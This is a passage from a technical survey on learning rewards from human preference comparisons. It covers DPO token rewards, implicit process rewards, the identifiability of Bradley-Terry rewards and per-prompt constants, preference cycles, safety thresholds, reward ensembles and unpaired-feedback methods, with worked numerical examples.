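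Both forms are unique, but this doesn't show which token earned the reward, because the uniqueness depends on normalisation conditions that don't come from the raters. The example has six token rewards, two for the first token and two for the second after each possible first token. Perfect knowledge of preferences among the four responses fixes three independent gaps in reward between them. Normalisation supplies the other three conditions, one at each point where the model chooses a token. GenARM requires the exponentials of the token rewards to add up to 1 at each point, and DPO requires this after weighting the exponentials by the reference probabilities.

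Trained models do often highlight sensible tokens. Rafailov and colleagues introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250k and the position to a management one. Their DPO model's token rewards picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' ρ gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in a harmless answer and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel" in a harmful one. A network trained on many prompts can learn that some words tend to appear in rejected responses. This comes from how the network generalises, not from the theorems, and generalisation can also go wrong at the level of tokens, as Razin and colleagues found. Both demonstrations use a few hand-picked examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

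### Implicit process rewards

The most systematic evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers want to score each step of a solution. A process reward model does this, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Because labelling steps is expensive, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* to train an outcome model in DPO's log-ratio form and compute the step scores from it.

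Their main proposition is that the log-ratio summed up to step t equals

β log E exp(r(y)/β),

where r is the model's own reward for the finished solution and the average is over the reference model's completions from step t. This is the soft value again, now including the reward earned so far. The proof is short. Since exp(r(y)/β) is π(y)/π_ref(y), averaging it over the reference model's completions replaces their reference probabilities with their probabilities under π, which add up to 1. Only the ratio for the steps already written is left.

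The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones with random parameters, as long as the reference gives every possible completion a positive probability. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own scores for finished solutions, but not that those scores track correctness. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the soft value lies between the plain average of r and its maximum. They argue that two common ways of labelling steps by sampling completions correspond to these extremes, one too low and the other too high, so a value in between could be more accurate. However, such a value may still be further from the truth than one of the extremes.

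The experiments are more persuasive. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. For each new problem, they then ranked up to 64 solutions by their lowest step score and chose the top one. Their models beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, a method whose step labels took about 38 times as much computation to collect. Ranking by the lowest step score tests how the reward is divided among steps. If they had ranked by the sum of the step scores, every division would have given the same ranking.

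However, good step scores did not make good policies. Only one of Yuan and colleagues' models improved at solving problems itself, and it was the worst at choosing solutions. The scores also did not need the exact form in the proposition. When Yuan and colleagues started from a strong model that had already been through preference training, they could leave out the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy, even though doing so changes the score of every step.

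*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several other methods that divide the same kind of outcome labels differently, including FreePRM, which assigns provisional labels to the steps based on whether the final answer was correct. Determining which division is right requires evidence about the steps themselves, because labels on final answers are not enough. When Yuan and colleagues added Math-Shepherd's step labels to their training data, their model did not improve.

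## What can comparisons not reveal, however many there are?

Labels on final answers could not determine how a reward divides among the steps of a solution, however many we collected. Comparisons also leave part of the reward for a whole response undetermined. To separate this problem from that of limited data, suppose we have unlimited labels, so that we know exactly how often people prefer each response in every pair they see. A reward function is identifiable if these probabilities determine it.

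### The per-prompt constant

Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward is not identifiable. Add any number f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ([r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)])

= σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The old and new rewards give every possible dataset the same probability, so no algorithm can tell them apart from comparisons. Statisticians therefore add a convention. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, require the scores to add up to zero. DPO's requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to 1 also sets the constant by convention instead of learning it from the comparisons.

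### When is missing information harmless?

Whether the information missing from comparisons matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test. Let D(r) be everything that unlimited data would show if r were the true reward, and let U(r) be what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. A learner that fits the data perfectly could end up with any reward r′ for which D(r′) = D(r). The missing information is harmless if D(r′) = D(r) always implies U(r′) = U(r).

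A data source determines the reward only up to changes that leave D(r) the same. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a particular use if none of those changes affect the result. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine a constant added to all the rewards for that prompt. That constant doesn't affect the best policy under the KL penalty, so the ambiguity is harmless for RLHF and DPO. It does matter for other uses, such as comparing the rewards of answers to different prompts.

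Skalse and colleagues analyze many data sources for environments with several steps. The table gives the equivalent results for a single prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

| Data source | Rewards it cannot tell from 2, 1, 0 | Fixes the best KL-penalised policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons, noise level known | 12, 11, 10 | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons, noise level unknown | 4, 2, 0 | No |
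| Noiseless comparisons | 100, 1, 0 | No |
| Noisy demonstrations, noise level known | 12, 11, 10 | Yes |
| Demonstrations of the best response only | 2, −50, 1 | No |

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate indicates how large the reward gap is. A labeller who makes Bradley-Terry errors picks the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2, while a labeller who never errs picks it every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise.

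The lost information affects which policy is best under the penalty. With the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the earlier example and β = 1, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give a best policy of about 78%, 17% and 4%. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 produce the same noiseless labels but give a best policy of about 63%, 34% and 3%. Asking about gambles would distinguish the two cases, because a labeller choosing between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C would be indifferent in the first case and take B in the second. Even then, noiseless labels would determine only the ratios of the gaps between rewards, not their size.

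Noiseless labels also break the fitting procedure. Bong and Rinaldo note that an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. In DPO, the loss therefore keeps falling as the losing response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

Each prompt has its own constant because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt, not because of the Bradley-Terry model. In the multi-step results of Skalse and colleagues, labellers can compare any two complete sequences, including ones with different starting points, and a single constant remains for the whole environment. If labellers could also compare fragments, including an empty fragment worth zero, the comparisons would determine the reward for every possible step. That would settle how to divide a reward among tokens, though people seem unlikely to give consistent answers about half a sentence.

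Demonstrations from a noisy expert, who writes each response with probability proportional to exp(r), leave the same constant undetermined as comparisons do. As with the implicit reward, the log of the expert's probability is r minus log Z. In environments with random outcomes, demonstrations leave more undetermined. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as 2 and 0, so the expert behaves the same way for both. A learner may then be badly wrong when it moves to an environment with different odds. Comparing the outcomes directly would distinguish the two cases.

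All of this assumes a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how preferences produce behaviour will ever be free of error. They are writing about demonstrations, but their argument should also apply to comparisons, because a labeller's choice is a kind of behaviour.

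### Unknown scale

It is a large assumption that the noise level is known. If τ measures how noisy the labellers are, the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/τ). Doubling both τ and every reward leaves this probability unchanged, so a 73% preference fits a reward gap of 1 with τ = 1 or a gap of 2 with τ = 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out this ambiguity for a method that weights several rewards to suit each user. RLHF and DPO set τ to 1 by convention, so the reward they learn is r/τ.

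Maximising the average of r/τ with penalty β gives the same policy as maximising the average of r with penalty βτ. An unknown scale therefore acts like a change in β. Developers who choose β by trying several values can compensate for it if τ is the same everywhere, but τ may well vary between topics. In the earlier example with two responses, the good one had a reference probability of 20%, a reward advantage of 1 and, with β = 1, a probability of 40% under the best policy. If labellers are twice as noisy on that topic, the learned reward advantage is 0.5 and the policy gives the good response a probability of only 29%. If they are half as noisy, the probability is 65%. The policy moves further from the reference on topics where people judge more consistently, even if no more is at stake there.

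The noise could also vary from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models labellers who pay more attention to some pairs than others and who lean towards a default option regardless of its reward. It proves that, with suitable defaults, any rewards can fit any set of preference probabilities. This is nearly trivial, because the defaults add one free number per pair. The case without defaults, where only attention varies, is more worrying, because any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does will fit perfectly. Noisy comparisons then carry no more information than noiseless ones.

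A different kind of question can supply the information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone do not determine them. It therefore adds the probability that the response clears each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1. If the judgements are normally distributed, its mean and spread must both be 1. These absolute judgements also fix the per-prompt constant, as long as labellers mean the same thing by each threshold on every prompt.

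### Responses that no chain of comparisons links

Even a single prompt can have several unknown constants. Suppose a prompt allows either a poem or a story, and labellers compare poems only with poems and stories only with stories. Adding 10 to every poem's reward changes none of these comparisons. Bong and Rinaldo state the general rule that if no comparison links two groups, no amount of data can rank an item in one against an item in the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about RLHF datasets in which each comparison stays within one domain.

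A chain of comparisons is enough to link two responses that nobody has compared directly. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry puts A's reward 2 above C's and predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time.

Unlike the per-prompt constant, these extra constants change the best policy. In the three-response example, suppose labellers compare only A and B. The best policy gives C a probability of 4% if C's reward is 0 and 87% if it is 5, yet both rewards fit the comparisons perfectly. With DPO, the comparisons also leave C's probability undetermined, because any policy with the right ratio of A's probability to B's minimises the loss.

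A method is consistent if its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. Rafailov and colleagues cite Bong and Rinaldo's work in support of DPO's consistency "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". One such assumption is that the comparisons are linked, and real datasets often don't meet it. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each conversation ends with a single pair of responses. Relabelling that pair, however many times, would give no information about a third response. A trained network does score the third response by generalising from similar text, but that score depends on the network as well as the comparisons.

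### Preferences that no reward function fits

The DPO theorem covers reward classes "consistent with" the Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry models. This condition excludes no reward function, because every reward function defines a Bradley-Terry model. However, preferences may not fit these models.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. As with the earlier 70% cycle, no reward function can match these preferences, because reward gaps around a cycle add up to zero.

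*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training still returns the closest fit, as measured by the KL divergence between actual and predicted choices, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compare it. The rewards for A, B and C can therefore change with these weights even when the labellers and their preferences stay the same. If the labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives A, B and C the same reward. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, it gives A 0.29, C 0 and B −0.29, so C ranks above B although two thirds of the labellers prefer B to C. If the frequent comparison is B with C instead, B ranks first and C last.

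More data will not remove this kind of error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward fitted them exactly but the closest-fitting reward stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to that reward for both sets, but the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original set and 6.6 for the altered one.

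Pukdee and colleagues also find that Bradley-Terry always holds when, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋). Developers can arrange this by taking good responses from one model and bad responses from another. If they instead create each good response by editing a bad one, the two are not independent, and Bradley-Terry may not fit.

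But a perfect fit of this kind is no evidence that the reward measures quality. Suppose the bad responses come from the reference policy and β = 1. The best policy is then π_ref multiplied by p₊/π_ref, which is p₊, so ideal DPO training would copy the model that wrote the good responses.

### Pooling people who disagree

Pooled preferences can mislead even when they contain no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. It asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to the 80% of users who have high incomes, worth −1 to each of them, and is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. Showing it then does more good than harm, with an average value of 1.2. But 80% of the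 labels are against showing it, so the learned reward ranks it lower. With only two options, Bradley-Terry fits these labels exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem.

In such cases, the reward model learns to rank responses by Borda count, an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that labellers compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any score. If we leave out a small regularisation term that they include, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the minimum of the loss. The predicted number rises with the response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

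This is sometimes what we want. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average utility if disagreement affects every response in the same way, as independent random errors would. In general, though, no algorithm can recover average utility even from unlimited comparisons, because a label records which option a person prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. In the grant example, if the information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, its average value would be −0.4, yet every label would be the same.

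Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide spread. In their test dataset, some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers. Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The spread is therefore a useful warning of disagreement, but the impossibility result still applies, and so does the problem of scale. In the version with a mean and a spread for each response, doubling all the means and spreads leaves every prediction unchanged.

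### Can a richer representation make things worse?

A reward model turns each response into a set of numerical features, called a representation or embedding, and computes a score from them. Two responses with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can hurt, because they separate responses that coarser features would merge, which can expose preference cycles that no score explains.

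Their example uses the Condorcet cycle above. A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give A and C the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference between them when the truth is two thirds for C. A model that uses both features can give all three different rewards, but it must then fit the whole cycle of preferences.

Dong and colleagues measure a reward's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts than the exact pooled probabilities would. They prove that this loss is the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that people treat differently, and an agreement cost, which comes from fitting a single score to the preferences that remain visible after merging. We can calculate both for the example, using the best possible reward for each set of features and drawing the two responses independently, as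 they do.

| | No features | First feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Total excess loss | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Dong and colleagues' lower bound | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Richer features create an agreement cost here, but the total stays the same. In general, if a richer representation keeps all the old features, the lowest achievable total can't rise, because the model can ignore the new features and give the same scores as before. But the share of the error that better features will never remove can rise.

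The lower bound in the table's last row is

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between the true preference probabilities and those left after merging, and P is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which each majority is at least 50% plus δ. The first term follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the KL divergence between two yes-or-no choices is at least twice the squared difference in their probabilities. For the second term, the log odds around such a cycle add up to at least 3ℓ, while the reward gaps add up to zero. The reward's errors on the three log odds must therefore total at least 3ℓ, and the loss from each error grows roughly with its square.

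As features are added, e can only fall. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on P rises, but not that P itself does. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal, which is too strong a claim about the best achievable reward, for the reason just given.

The bound also covers only rewards whose predictions for each pair are no more extreme than the pooled preferences, which Dong and colleagues call a mild condition. Suppose people are split evenly between A and B and between B and C, but 90% prefer A to C. The condition then requires A, B and C to have equal rewards, whereas the best fit puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C, each with a predicted preference of 64%. The bound therefore excludes the best fit, which is the reward one would want it to cover.

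Dong and colleagues extend the result to DPO by using features of each successive prefix and writing the implicit reward as a sum over tokens. Under a condition that keeps different prefixes distinguishable, the sum adds no loss, because one can divide any score for a whole response among its tokens. The split into embedding loss and agreement loss still holds. The first term of the stated bound should be 2e rather than 8e, by Pinsker's inequality. In the example with no features, 8e would be 0.148, about four times the actual excess loss. The proof also relies on the limit on extreme predictions, which the DPO theorem omits.

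The experiments use simulated labellers and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). Dong and colleagues converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and took features from two pretrained sentence encoders. As they increased the number of features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, for both explicit rewards and DPO. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

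The theory predicts the shift from one kind of loss to the other. The rise in total loss needs another explanation, at least in the simulations, where each larger representation kept the earlier features. One possibility is incomplete fitting, since the explicit rewards were fitted by gradient descent. The DPO curves came from a single fixed policy, whose implicit rewards were averaged over responses with the same features, and no policy was trained for each representation. These curves are therefore weak evidence that a developer should choose a poorer representation, though they suggest that pooled human preferences contain disagreement that no encoder will fix.

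### Preference models without a single score

If no score fits, one can choose a policy without using a score. Rafailov and colleagues describe an approach from research on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns by comparing actions. The goal is a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. In the Condorcet cycle, this policy picks A, B and C a third of the time each. This policy doesn't change if labellers compare one pair more often than the others, so the approach avoids the arbitrary rankings that the closest Bradley-Terry fit can produce.

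A general preference model doesn't measure how good a response is, only how likely it is to be preferred to another given response. It also has much more to learn. For 100 responses, it has 4,950 separate probabilities, while a reward function has 99 independent differences between rewards. Chains of comparisons no longer help, because knowing how A does against B and how B does against C implies nothing about how A does against C. Students who need the Pell Grant are no better off, because 80% of users prefer not to see it mentioned and the von Neumann winner therefore never mentions it.

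Another approach is to give each response several scores, one for each objective. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) does this, and lets labellers say that two options are equally good or that they are incomparable, as when one car drives faster and the other more safely. With one plausible choice of settings, its model predicts that an option 3 points better on both speed and safety wins 84% of the time. If the option is 3 points better on speed but 3 points worse on safety, the model predicts that labellers call the pair incomparable 94% of the time.

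Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives up a complete ranking and, usually, a single best behaviour, leaving only a set of trade-offs. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats conflicts sensibly has a convex loss, so training may stop at a solution that is not the best fit. The labels also now leave more than constants undetermined. Swapping the speed and safety scores of every option changes none of the model's predictions, so someone has to find out from other evidence which score is which.

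The model doesn't explain Condorcet's cycle either. When labellers express a clear preference, the odds depend only on the difference between the two options' total scores, so the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with the total score as the reward.

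## When does the missing per-prompt constant matter?

If Bradley-Terry holds and chains of comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, the data determine every reward gap within a prompt and leave only one constant per prompt undetermined. That constant's value in a trained reward model depends on the model's starting weights and on how it generalises. This is harmless for many uses of a reward model, but in others it can reverse the result.

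### Uses that the constant cannot affect

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change how the responses rank, so best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, returns the same response. The best policy under the KL penalty also stays the same, as shown earlier. Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), remove the constant. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and rewards of 103, 102 and 101 both become 1, 0 and −1.

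Even when the constant doesn't change the best policy, it can make that policy harder to find. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it can raise the variance of policy gradients, which algorithms such as PPO use to improve a policy. These algorithms sample a response and multiply its reward by the gradient of its log probability. That gradient averages zero over the policy's own responses, so the constant can add noise to the estimate without changing its average.

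If a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and its only parameter is the log odds of the first, the gradient of the log probability is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying these by rewards of 1 and 0 gives gradient estimates of 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the estimates to 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is now 50.25, so the same precision requires about 40,000 times as many samples.

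The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward for a typical response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues mention using either a learned value function, which can be hard to train, or the reward of a human-written response. DPO's form of the reward needs neither, because it already has β log Z(x) subtracted. Once the policy is optimal, this reward minus the KL term is zero for every response, so the noise disappears.

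### How much do scores drift between prompts?

Measurements suggest the drift is large. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and plotted each score against the response's rank among the 100. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt, so the same score could indicate a good response to one prompt and a mediocre one to another.

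*Poolwise* (2026) estimates what share of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models and −0.01 for human ratings of responses to the same prompts. (Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true share is about zero.) On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen released models, compared with 0.26 for human ratings.

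These shares don't directly measure error, because putting all the scores through the same increasing function can change the shares without changing which responses a filter keeps. The score differences between prompts also seem to contain some information about which prompts get good answers. Where human ratings varied between prompts, a response's score was related to the human rating of another response to the same prompt, even after controlling for the response's own rating. Reward models presumably learn this information because responses with similar text features win comparisons on many prompts, but the comparisons don't guarantee that it is right.

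### Absolute thresholds

Developers often want to know whether a response is harmful, not just whether it is more harmful than another. Suppose a cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses, and the developer treats any score above 0 as harmful. If the model scores two answers to the same prompt 1 and −1, adding 3 to both scores would classify both answers as harmful, and subtracting 3 would classify both as harmless. All three versions fit the comparisons equally well.

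Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fix the zero point with a second kind of label. Their crowdworkers ranked responses by harmlessness and also marked each one as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l)).

Here C is the cost, y_w is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the ordinary comparison loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues show that each safety label amounts to a Bradley-Terry comparison with an imaginary response on the boundary, whose cost is 0. Since that boundary is at 0 for every prompt, no prompt has a free constant any more.

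Dai and colleagues train a model to maximise a separate reward for helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. The training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ whenever the average cost is above the limit. A constant in the cost matters because it changes how λ is adjusted. If λ were fixed, the constant would lower the objective equally for every response to a prompt and have no effect on training. Without the safety labels, Dai and colleagues would have had to fix λ in advance. They tried seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjusted λ did.

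Three rounds of training reduced harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, but each round also added new data, so the labels do not account for the whole reduction. The comparisons also helped, since using only a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because k responses give k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels. But in the loss above, every pair contributes one comparison term and two label terms. The comparison term also doesn't force a harmless response above zero, since costs of −1 and −3 satisfy it just as well as 1 and −1. The paper does, however, give examples of safe responses that Dai and colleagues' cost model scored 0.80 and 0.70, and so classed as unsafe. Although labels fix the zero point in principle, a trained model can still put particular responses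 on the wrong side of it. In the third round, the cost model classified 85.88% of test responses correctly.

Some later work keeps the threshold without using the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains its cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, then treats scores above 0 as harmful. A statistical guarantee about these scores is a guarantee about harm only if zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses, and the comparisons don't determine where zero falls.

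The same difficulty arises when judging quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry scores provide no trusted threshold for accepting a response. Its reward model instead predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. A bounded scale alone does not fix the level, because raising both responses' ratings by one leaves the predicted preference unchanged unless a rating reaches the top. The method therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to indicate which part of the scale to use. The labels changed average benchmark accuracy by less than one point for all four model sizes. That is unsurprising if the benchmarks mostly compare responses to the same prompt, since scores at the wrong level can still rank them correctly.

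### Ranking and filtering across prompts

Developers also use reward models to choose training data, for example by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of all responses in a dataset. If one prompt's responses deserve scores of 2 and 1 and another's deserve 0 and −1, a filter that keeps the top two of the four should keep the first prompt's responses. If the reward model adds 5 to both of the second prompt's scores, the filter keeps the second prompt's responses instead.

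One could subtract each prompt's average score before filtering, but this also removes real differences between prompts. A prompt with only bad responses would then contribute its least bad one as though it were good. *Poolwise* tested this kind of centring with twelve reference responses per prompt and concluded that the raw scores contained information about prompts that was useful for selection.

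Comparing responses to different prompts addresses the problem directly. With enough of these comparisons, the only unknown constant left is one shared by all prompts, as in the multi-step environments described earlier, and it does not affect rankings.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend these comparisons for a different reason: they produce more accurate labels. The paper assumes that labellers make fewer mistakes when the reward gap is larger. In one example, rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and labellers choose correctly with probability σ(|gap|), so about 67.5% of labels are correct. If the average reward also varies between prompts with variance 1, gaps between responses to different prompts are larger, and the figure rises to about 72.5%.

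They tested this with six language models and 40,000 comparisons per run, and measured how much each learned reward model improved best-of-500 selection. Comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. In that case, comparisons within a prompt often produced a reward model that didn't help at all. The advantage shrank when they paired the best and worst of ten responses.

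The experiment does not test whether the learned constants are right. Best-of-n selection does not depend on them, and the labeller was another reward model. If that model learned from comparisons within prompts, as most do, the constants it passed on were arbitrary. It is also unclear how consistently people could judge whether a poem is better than an answer about tax. They would need some common standard, such as how well each response serves the person who asked.

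### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. A cautious way to combine them is to take the lowest score, so that a response needs a high score from every model. Here are two models' scores for responses a and b, before and after adding 5 to the second model's scores.

| | a | b | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 2 | a |
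| Second model | 0 | 1 | b |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | b |
| Second model plus 5 | 5 | 6 | b |
| New minimum | 3 | 2 | a |

The ensemble switches from b to a, though neither model's ranking has changed. Initially, the second model's scores determine the choice because they are lower for both responses. After the change, the first model's scores determine it. Taking the average would avoid this, because adding 5 to one model's scores raises the average for both responses by 2.5.

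Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and median "meaningless" when models have different constants. Their repair adds a small penalty to the loss on each pair:

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², where η is a small positive number.

This pushes the two scores towards a sum of zero and does not depend on the gap between them. In the example, the first model's scores would become 0.5 and −0.5, and the second's −0.5 and 0.5. Both minimums are then −0.5, so they tie, which makes sense when two models disagree equally strongly.

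The penalty makes the models comparable, but it does not recover the true level. It centres a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones on the same value, so it would not help with a harm threshold. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need the penalty.

Reward models can disagree about which response is best even when their per-prompt constants match. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. More than half the time, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest reward to different responses out of 16, which a difference in per-prompt constants cannot cause.

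### Non-linear combinations

The missing constant doesn't matter in a weighted sum of rewards, because the constants add up to another constant, but it can matter in any non-linear function of a reward. Suppose a developer wants diminishing returns and replaces the reward r with log σ(r), which flattens out as r grows. The table shows how strongly the best policy then favours the better of two responses, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities.

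| Original rewards | Rewards after log σ | Better response is more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | −0.127 and −0.313 | 1.20 |
| 7 and 6 | −0.0009 and −0.0025 | 1.002 |
| −3 and −4 | −3.05 and −4.02 | 2.64 |

All three rows fit the same comparisons, yet the policy barely changes in the second and changes a lot in the third.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by first subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt:

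u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The constant cancels in the subtraction, and u becomes the log of the probability that people prefer y to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled responses.

The transformation changes the reward gaps on purpose. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw rewards and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, although people would hardly notice the difference in quality. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

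It also changes what a sum of rewards means. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards have equal sums, but the transformed rewards favour the first response by a factor of about 1.8, the ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.45 × 0.99. If the two judgements are independent, these products are the probabilities that each response is good in both respects. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, adding transformed rewards produced better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than adding raw rewards, at every strength of KL penalty tested.

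The choice of reference now sets the baseline for each prompt, as the constant did. With the 85th percentile as the reference, "good" means good relative to what the model already writes for that prompt, so a response to a hard question may count as good even if it is poor.

### Unpaired data

Many chatbots collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. DPO cannot use this feedback directly, because β log Z(x) cancels only when there are two responses to subtract. With one response, the equation is

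r(x, y) − β log Z(x) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

and someone has to supply Z(x). Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second function V(x) to stand in for β log Z(x). Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), minimises the squared difference between the two sides over both the policy and V. They prove that the best policy and the true β log Z(x) are the only solution if the data include every response that the reference policy can produce.

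V(x) resembles the baseline in a policy gradient. Leaving out a baseline adds noise but no bias when the responses are sampled from the policy being trained, because the gradient of the log probability then averages to zero. Here the responses come from a fixed dataset, where that average is generally not zero, so leaving out V(x) biases the result.

In the two-response example from the first section, the best policy with β = 1 raises the probability of the good response from 20% to about 40%. Suppose the rewards are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, and 90% of the responses in the dataset are bad. Minimising the squared difference with V fixed at zero gives the good response a probability of only about 11%, less than before training. Both rewards are so high that the loss pushes up the probability of both responses, and it pushes harder on the bad one because it appears more often in the dataset.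 If V is free to vary, it settles at about 10.3 and the probability of the good response reaches 40%.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an earlier method for unpaired feedback, assumes that Z is the same for every prompt in a batch. Richemond and colleagues found that DRO clearly outperformed KTO with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

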